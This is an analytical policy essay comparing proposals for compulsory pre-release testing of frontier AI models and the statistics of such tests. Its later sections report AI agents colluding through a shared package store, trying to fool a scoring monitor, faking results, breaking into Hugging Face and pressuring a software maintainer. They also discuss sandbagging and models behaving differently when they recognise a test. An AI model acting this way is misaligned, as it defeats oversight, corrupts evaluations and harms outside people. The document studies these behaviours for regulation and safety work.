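In an essay published in June, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic (2026) published an accompanying framework with more detail on thresholds, evaluators and penalties.

In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision, and industry would provide most of the money. Developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the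 United States.

Two bipartisan bills in the House of Representatives differ on who would do the testing. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would rely on private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would assign testing to the NSA. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

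| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Powerful foundation models, under Commerce Department rules | Over 10²⁶ training operations, with the strictest duties for the largest developers | Over 10²⁵ training operations, from developers above a revenue or spending threshold | Models above benchmark scores that the body sets |
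| Tester | NSA | Licensed private verifiers | Independent evaluators, private or public | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research that worsens these | Cyberattacks, biological threats, deception, evasion of safeguards |
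| Time limit | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | None per model; a report at least every six months | None per model; a risk report every six months | Up to 30 days at the voluntary stage, none given for the compulsory one |
| Who can block release | NSA, through its recommendations | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A government agency, possibly only through a court | The body, once passing is compulsory |
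| If the tester is late | The developer may release | The developer may release | The developer may release but risks a penalty | Not settled |

*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 9 September the company requested common protocols for testing and independent assessment, rules on reporting incidents, and compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. Alignment here means that a model does what its developers intend. A gate could be anything from a manager's signature to a government veto, so the request commits OpenAI to less than it seems to. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar complaint about an OpenAI policy blueprint in June, saying that it read like a list of obligations but that each one depended on things somebody still had to build.

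The strictest proposals would make it illegal to deploy a system without an evaluation. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposed bill that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published on 4 December, would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous systems. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. According to the text on Congress.wiki, a developer that deployed an advanced system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

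### Testing a model or inspecting its developer

Of the four designs in the table, only Gottheimer's bill and the later stage of Hassabis's plan require an outside test of the finished model before release. The FRONTIER Act has the verifier assess the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and precautions. This assessment is similar to the full quality assurance that TÜV Rheinland carried out at PIP.

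The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers stronger tools than TÜV Rheinland used. They can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If a new capability makes an earlier assessment wrong, the verifier has seven days to report it to the developer and the government. The government can also order an extra assessment at any time. But a developer may release a new model between two reports, and on the day of release it has to publish only its own account of the risks.

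The bill also sets a loose standard for a good result, accepting precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is closer to licensing a medicine than to conformity assessment. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, so two verifiers could reach different answers about similar models. Manufacturers say this happens with notified bodies and medical devices.

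Anthropic's framework is milder than Amodei's essay suggests. The essay compares a model to an aircraft that cannot fly until it has passed testing, whereas the framework would have developers "regularly" engage an evaluator, who publishes a review of their latest risk report. The proposed penalties are fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. A developer could therefore release a model before hearing the evaluator's objections. The framework presents the penalties as options and suggests that legislators might begin with the lighter ones.

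Inspecting the developer can cover models that never leave the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier's work includes internal use as well as release, and large developers must send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A test done only when a company wants to release a model would come too late for some dangers, such as the escapes of OpenAI's agents during testing.

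In June, Amodei asked for something like an aircraft certificate, but his November proposals would move the check much earlier. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, reports that he would require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and would let the government block either step. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with "employee-like access", and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to help develop its successor.

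### When the tester runs out of time

Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA has 30 days to review a model and may take 30 more. The developer generally has to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but may release it if the government misses its deadline.

Under this bill, a company could release a model on day 61 even if no one had finished testing it. This addresses a common complaint about compulsory assessment, that slow assessors keep good products off the market, but it moves the risk from the developer to the public, since the model might help someone build a chemical weapon. In the EU, by contrast, the maker of a new pacemaker has to wait if its notified body is late.

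The bill's value therefore depends on how many models the NSA can test at once. Several large developers could submit models in the same month, and each substantial modification needs a new review. The rules would also have to pause the 60-day period while the NSA waited for information from a developer. Otherwise a developer that answered slowly could use up the 60 days and then lawfully release the model.

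The FRONTIER Act accounts for an initial shortage of assessors by giving very large developers a year to hire a verifier after the government first licenses one with capacity to take on the work. This avoids the EU's mistake with medical devices, where the duty began before there was anyone to carry it out. However, a single verifier with room for one client would be enough to start the one-year period for every developer. Under the bill, GAO, Congress's audit office, would also report each year on whether there are enough verifiers.

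### Who can say no

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Any order would have to describe the source of the danger and state the criteria for lifting the order, and a final order would need a written factual basis. The 12 June letter to Anthropic included neither such criteria nor a specific concern.

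The bill also sets a demanding test, which might well have changed the outcome in June. The risk must be imminent and must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the danger is that a model could help with a cyber weapon, that help must be "not publicly available". The dispute over Fable 5 was about this point, and the bill would have required the Secretary to settle it in writing rather than leave it to private talks. However, the Commerce Department would keep its export-control powers, and a future Secretary might find those more convenient.

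Anthropic's framework would limit officials further. One option would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own judgment of the danger. Another would require it to go to court for every penalty, with provisional measures in emergencies. Anthropic has good reason to want these limits, which protect a company from a hostile administration. But if the evaluator misses a danger, an official who has spotted it may have no power to act.

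Hassabis's standards body would have no such power until passing its tests became compulsory, and he leaves open who would decide when the tests are good enough to be made compulsory. FINRA can discipline stockbrokers because federal law requires most of them to belong to it. The new body would need similar backing from Congress. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, who warns that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all welcomed the plan within a day, perhaps partly because it would demand little of them at first.

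Mowshowitz doubts that any of the proposals to require testing and audits would change much unless a bad result has consequences, because the major developers already test their models and let outsiders test them too.

### The aircraft comparison and the Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei's comparison with aircraft is appealing because the FAA requires testing before sale and can ground planes afterwards, and American air travel is very safe. But the FAA relies heavily on manufacturers when certifying aircraft. It does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the work on its behalf.

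Boeing installed software called MCAS on the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, and key FAA officials either did not learn of the change or did not understand what it meant. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that Boeing had withheld crucial information.

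Amodei's proposal avoids part of this problem because no developer's employee would sign on the government's behalf. The tester would be a government agency or an authorised private organisation, and Anthropic's framework rules out evaluators with a financial interest in the developer.

Evaluators would still depend on what developers show them, and developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. MCAS also became dangerous through a change that the people checking it did not properly review, and AI models change far more often than aircraft. Anthropic's framework requires new documents when a model becomes "materially more capable" or its safeguards "materially weaker", but the developer would presumably judge first whether a change is material. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because it requires the government to write criteria for what counts as a substantial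 modification.

Time is another difficulty. The FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX, an update of an existing aircraft, and its review still did not prevent the crashes. A leading AI company may release several models in one year, and a regulator with 30 or 60 days could not examine each one as thoroughly as the FAA examines a plane.

Withdrawing a product after release works less well for AI models than for aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration kept the Boeing 737 MAX out of the air for 20 months while Boeing repaired it. A regulator could similarly suspend a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded. To keep a dangerous open-weight model out of use, a regulator would therefore have to identify the danger before release.

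Aviation owes much of its safety record to investigators who study each accident and make the whole industry correct the cause. The state laws and most federal proposals copy this part of the system through incident reporting, which is probably the easiest part to copy. But incident reporting is a poor substitute for testing before release if the first accident could be a pandemic.

### Incumbents and "regulatory capture"

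David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, has been the most prominent opponent of these plans. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his August remarks, in which he called Hassabis's standards body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in line for testing while the United States fell behind.

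In September, Sacks went further and told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them (post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He argued that their companies led the field and so needed nobody's permission. Insisting on regulation first, he said, would show that they wanted regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

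The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy obligations would crush new companies that cannot afford them. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains more precisely how this could happen. If only three firms qualify as assessors and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage can keep a newcomer out as effectively as a ban. The article credits the FRONTIER Act with recognizing this danger but questions whether it does enough.

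Supporters reply that the rules exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed verifier only for developers that had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the previous three years. Anthropic's thresholds are lower, at $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending, but still far above a start-up's revenue or spending. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier.

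These exemptions weaken the charge of protecting incumbents but leave a gap in safety. A well-funded laboratory could spend $20 billion on the most capable model yet and avoid the FRONTIER Act's verifier because it had not yet sold much. The bill also lets the government raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If dangerous models become cheaper to train, as Anthropic's framework suggests they may, more of them will fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

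Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with it. An incumbent looking for protection would normally want a single national rule that overrides the states and shields it from lawsuits. But Anthropic already does most of what it wants the law to require, so compulsory testing would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does little. The industry is divided. CCIA opposed compulsory audits in New York, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry resistance to audits in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act.

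Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily is flawed because a company that slows down alone loses ground to one that does not. Amodei made this point in his September essay, arguing that regulation also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Anthropic has followed the advice to a small extent. It says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Regulatory capture is a bigger risk in some designs than in others. Hassabis's body would depend on industry funding and would at first develop its tests in consultation with the companies being tested. He wants independent experts on its board and, later, tests kept secret from developers. An agency like the NSA would be harder for companies to capture but easier for a president to misuse. Sacks's complaint about queues is more practical, and the EU's experience with medical devices supports it. Gottheimer's deadline is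 one way to address it.

### Is a model speech?

A developer could argue that a compulsory test violates the First Amendment. American courts have treated computer code as expression since the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls on encryption software. An appeals court panel ruled in his favour in 1999, holding that the government could not make him get a licence before publishing his source code. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

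Later decisions gave the government more room. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not any message in it. The government could defend a test of whether a model can break into a power company's computers on the same ground. A test of which facts about pathogens a model will explain would be harder to defend, because the model's output is information that people read. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by excluding risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form.

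A test like China's, with its list of forbidden political opinions, would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Even the state transparency laws carry some legal risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and other disputed content, because those parts probably compelled the companies to speak on controversial subjects. A report on whether a model can help make a weapon is more technical and closer to an ordinary safety disclosure, so it should be easier to defend.

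Courts would probably care a good deal about procedure, so a short deadline, published criteria and quick access to a judge would help a testing law survive a legal challenge. Gottheimer's bill includes a short deadline. The FRONTIER Act provides for written reasons and, according to Amuse on X, some judicial review, though it limits review of provisional orders.

### Losing ground to China

Sacks predicted in August that China would win if the United States required approval before release. He also thinks China is very unlikely to join an international agreement to slow down. TechCentral notes that Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every frontier model, wherever it was developed, but does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. The United States could keep an untested Chinese model out of its own market more easily than it could stop Americans from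 downloading the weights.

The objection is weaker against a short test than Sacks suggests. China's own filing process delays new chatbots in Beijing by two months on average, the same as the maximum delay under Gottheimer's bill. A test before release also does not stop a company from using the model internally or training the next one.

Amodei's November proposals are more open to the objection that they would help China catch up, because a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model may help to build its successor would slow research itself. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways. He supports three bills on chips and export controls for that purpose. Whether this is enough depends on how long the American lead is and how well export controls work, and both could change within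 a year.

### The votes in Congress

A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other risks, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House in the Congress that meets in January 2027. If every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win those votes, since several Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have pushed for action.

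President Trump opposes binding regulation and could veto the bill. To override him, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. That means at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin doubts that enough Republicans would vote for a strong bill unless another incident shocks people at least as much as the summer's hacks did.

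If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends, it will lapse, and Gottheimer and Obernolte would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties, a respectable start but far short of 290, which is two-thirds of the House. It also lists several competing plans, including Senator Mark Warner's proposal for a federal process to test and verify models. Some Democrats want more than testing. Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, repeated his call for the ban in response to Amodei's November essay.

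Winning Republican votes could involve overriding state AI laws. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have barred states from laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development". According to Insurance Journal (2026), this would have stopped states from requiring tests before release. LawAI, a legal research group, says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state AI laws. The later FRONTIER Act overrides them more narrowly. If Democrats agreed to override state laws in return for a weak federal test, the country could have less protection than the states might have provided.

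Supporters could also attach a testing requirement to a bill that the president would find hard to reject, such as the annual defence authorisation. Congress used one of these bills to order the framework that became the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification. Trump might still veto the bill, as he did in December 2020, but both chambers overrode that veto within ten days.

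## What an evaluation before release would have to show

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before anyone releases it or puts it to use. Most of the American proposals leave an agency or the assessors to write the test. Making it compulsory requires someone to specify which models need it and what result is good enough. The pass mark is harder to set, because a test can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that it is safe.

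### Which models need a test

A law can select models by the computing power used to train them, by what they can do, or by the size of the company behind them.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Easy to measure and audit | Says little about what the model can do |
| Measured capability | After testing | Aims at the danger itself | Someone has to test the model to find out whether it needs a test |
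| Company revenue or spending | At any time | Spares small firms | Misses a dangerous model from a company below the threshold |

The AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while the FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶. This tenfold gap suggests that nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient.

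The World Internet Conference avoids the problem by defining frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed compute threshold. Its definition includes models that lead in one specialised field, and a small model for designing proteins could matter a great deal without coming near 10²⁵ operations. It also accepts that the frontier moves when people give a model new tools or permissions. This definition works for a report, but a company needs to know its duties before it builds a model. A trigger based only on capabilities also rewards careless testing, since a developer that finds no dangerous capability avoids the full evaluation.

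The most workable rule would probably use training compute to trigger a short screening test, and the test result to decide whether the model needs a full evaluation. Legislators could then set the compute threshold fairly low, because most models above it would face only the screening. They could also require screening for specialised models in particular subjects. Smaller companies could still pay lower fees, but company size is a poor reason to exempt a model that has failed a screening test.

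### Model, product or company

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a test of the bare model would have given one result for both, instead of the two results that testing the finished products would have given.

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what someone could do after stealing it or bypassing its protections, but overstates the danger from ordinary customers. Testing the model with its safeguards on measures what those customers can do, but the result holds only as long as the safeguards work. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release.

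Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, make the product harder to define. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. An agent's risks depend partly on which accounts and tools the customer connects, which the tester can't know in advance.

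Inspecting the company's risk management also covers internal models, but it can miss a dangerous product, as happened at PIP.

A law could set an order for these checks. The tester would first test the bare model, and the results would determine how strong the product's safeguards have to be. The tester would then check whether they are that strong. If a model can't help make a nerve agent even with its safeguards off, the tester doesn't need to run thousands of trials to see whether it refuses. Inspecting the company would mainly be a check that the product on sale is the one that was tested.

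### Why a pass proves less than a fail

A tester who sees a model break into a test network once knows that it can, but learns much less if it fails. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have had too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. It may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A negative result is therefore only as convincing as the test's elicitation, the effort made to bring out the most a model can do.

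A pass mark for a dangerous capability has to specify the effort put into the test as well as a score. Besides requiring that the model fail to complete the attack, the rule has to set how many attempts the model gets, what tools and how much computing power it has, and how skilled the people helping it must be.

Safeguards are different, because testers can measure how often they fail. A regulator can therefore set a maximum failure rate and calculate how much testing is needed to show that a product stays within it.

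### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a chatbot gives dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. A tester sends it *n* independent requests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. At any higher rate, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000.

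The bound means more when one converts it into failures per day. The last column assumes that users send 10 million requests a day of the kind tested:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | About 1 in 1 million | 10 |

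The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the test can't show that. The kind of request matters just as much. If the limit applies only to requests for help with nerve agents, and 1,000 people a day make one, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means one failure every ten days. A rule that gives a rate without saying "of what" is close to meaningless. (China's filing gives both, but its limits are loose enough to allow 100 bad answers in 1,000.)

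Requiring zero failures would also reject some good products. A chatbot that fails once in 100,000 requests has a tenth of the failure rate the rule allows, yet it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. The regulator could instead require about 47,000 trials and allow one failure, which supports the same bound on the failure rate.

Retakes make it easier to pass by chance. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 requests on average has a 5% chance of completing a test of about 30,000 requests without a failure. If its developer can take the test 20 times and submit the best result, the chance of at least one clean run is 64%. The rule must therefore require developers to report every run. It must also set a minimum accuracy for grading, because if the grader misses half of the failures, the true upper bound on the failure rate is twice the calculated one.

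All this is feasible for short questions, which a computer can send and grade by the thousand, but not for long tasks. Some simulated cyberattacks take an agent 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so 30,000 trials would take 900 billion tokens.

### Attackers don't sample at random

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 questions may give the tester little more information than the 300 questions would.

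Test results also depend on wording and method. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which small changes of syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a joint exercise with Singapore and other partners on how to test agents. In its account, AISI says that "small methodological changes" had a large effect on results in earlier exercises. A pass mark therefore needs a fixed test method, or developers will look for the method that gives them the best score.

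The assumption does not hold for attackers, because they search for requests the model fails on. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, software that makes 30,000 varied attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Once one wording works, the attacker can reuse it and post it online, and from then on the average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger.

A rule on deliberate misuse needs a different measure, such as how many days a skilled team with a stated budget takes to get past the safeguards. The "high" level of the EU's cybersecurity certificates is similarly based on attackers with skill and resources. If a team fails to get past the safeguards in ten days, a different team, or the same team with more time, might still succeed.

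Levy and Perl propose a certificate for accidental failures. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the certificate covers. Software then makes many small random changes to sample inputs and records how close the system comes to a wrong answer each time. The method assumes that these scores follow a normal distribution, which allows it to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in the sample. It then averages the estimates over many inputs and adds a margin of error.

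The proposal's main contribution is to separate the political decision from the measurement. Officials would have to state publicly how much risk they accept, and anyone with access to the system could repeat the test against the same numbers.

The mathematics is less convincing for frontier models. Levy and Perl use the example of a car's emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, but they don't test a real one. They calculate their margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for averages, which would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples to reach a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence. With language models, random typing errors often produce scores that don't fit a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds, although in one check the estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the true values. The method also doesn't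 account for attackers.

### How much effort is enough?

The best recent evidence on elicitation comes from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which measured how models' scores on the same tasks changed with different token budgets. On AISI's own set of short hacking challenges, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. A tester who stopped below 10 million tokens would have recorded that the agents could not solve those tasks.

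AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the most capable models, the horizon on hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the limit had been 20 million, every model in the study would have appeared unable to complete the attack.

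Increasing the token budget from 1 million to 10 million raised scores on software tasks by about 25%, but on a set of health questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. If so, small budgets are a bigger problem in tests of cyberattack ability than in tests of biological advice, where the model gets no such feedback.

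*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind these results, describes simple methods. The researchers gave each attempt 5 million to 30 million tokens, roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. They had the model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of memory, and let it submit up to 999 answers. Allowing so many answers is realistic for a hacker who can keep trying, but less so for someone who has one chance to get a dangerous step right.

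Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in hacking ability is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A budget that is adequate when a law passes may therefore be too small a few years later. Instead of fixing a budget, the rule could require testers to raise it until the score stops rising, and to publish the score at each budget. If the score is still rising when the money or time runs out, the tester should have to report it as a lower bound, not a pass.

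### Models that recognise tests

Even generous elicitation may mislead if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from 13 well-known benchmarks and other tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from.

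A model's score is how often it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.89. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best.

These scores measure a model's ability to judge realism when asked. They don't show whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on its answer, and they assume it replies honestly. The choice of transcripts also matters. Every model rated conversations by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and among real transcripts, the model that wrote them explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

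Larger models also seem to be better at recognizing when they are being evaluated. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues looked for signs of this recognition in the internal activity of 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters, and found that it grew with size along a regular curve.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from November 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, but misbehaved more. This would be expected if it had been behaving well partly because it suspected a test, although suppressing those features may have affected more than its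 suspicions.

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes a study by AISI and the research company Goodfire, which found that newer open-weight models write more often that they are being tested, and that this inflates their safety scores. Such remarks roughly doubled between two versions of one model that differed only in about three more weeks of training. But in another experiment, researchers inserted or deleted these remarks in the reasoning of eight open-weight models and saw only small changes in the answers. Neither result is much evidence about a model that recognises a test and doesn't mention it.

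*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the results were unreliable. A compulsory scheme needs a rule for such inconclusive tests. Counting them as passes would benefit models that recognise tests, while counting them as fails may delay a developer by months because the tester wrote an unconvincing scenario.

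Better scenarios make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. A rule could require testers to measure how recognisable each test is and report that next to the score. It could also let an evaluator return "no conclusion", with a short deadline for a better test.

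### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that the trouble began with faulty test questions. ExploitGym estimates that some 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

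OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all shared a store of software packages. About 1,200 of them used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the answers. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their task.

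According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained administrator-level access to a cluster of Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other notes in the package store, and some reach the internet |
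| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents using the store as a message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the store, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI (2026) described as a prototype that "was never intended for public release". A law that requires an evaluation before release would therefore never have applied to it. Requiring the evaluation before the first internal use would not have been enough either, because the break-in happened during a test, and agents had begun passing notes during training two months before that.

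The incident also casts doubt on test records. At least 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR studied contained commands or results that agents had faked. All the fakes METR found were small experiments, but more skilful ones would be harder to spot. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how agents had obtained their answers, so answers obtained by cheating could have counted as successes.

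METR's account also has limits. OpenAI had cut off access to the main model, so the investigators could not query it. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, for much of the reading, and they admit that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the text, though METR says that no undisclosed removal was important to the conclusions.

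Government testers can lose control in the same way. On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 of those actions taken by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it found out what they had done only because general security software flagged unusual traffic. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

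AISI can't yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. If they did believe this, recognising a test made them behave worse.

Compulsory evaluation would mean more tests like these, run by more organisations with safeguards off. The law therefore needs a containment rule that binds testers as well as developers and applies from training onwards. AISI's changes are a reasonable start. It will justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default, monitor its tests live and be able to block an action, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. OpenAI's experience suggests adding logs that agents can't reach and naming a person who must stop a test after an alert like the one on 27 June.

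### What evaluators need to see

OpenAI let METR read the agents' raw reasoning, so METR could explain why they attacked Hugging Face. An outsider with only a customer's access would have seen what the agents did but would have had to guess why.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests based on a model's visible answers are no longer enough to detect deception and similar behaviour, because models increasingly recognise tests and adapt. White-box access means access to the model's internal workings. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment required this access because nobody can suppress a model's internal features through a chat interface.

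The EU's rules already let the Commission demand this kind of access. A rule requiring evaluations would need to guarantee evaluators at least a version of the model without safeguards, its raw reasoning, permission to examine its internal activity, and enough computing capacity to finish on time. Computing capacity is easy to overlook, but during METR's visits the investigators could not have got through the transcripts if OpenAI had not raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Evaluators could do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises, as METR did, so that the model's weights never leave the site.

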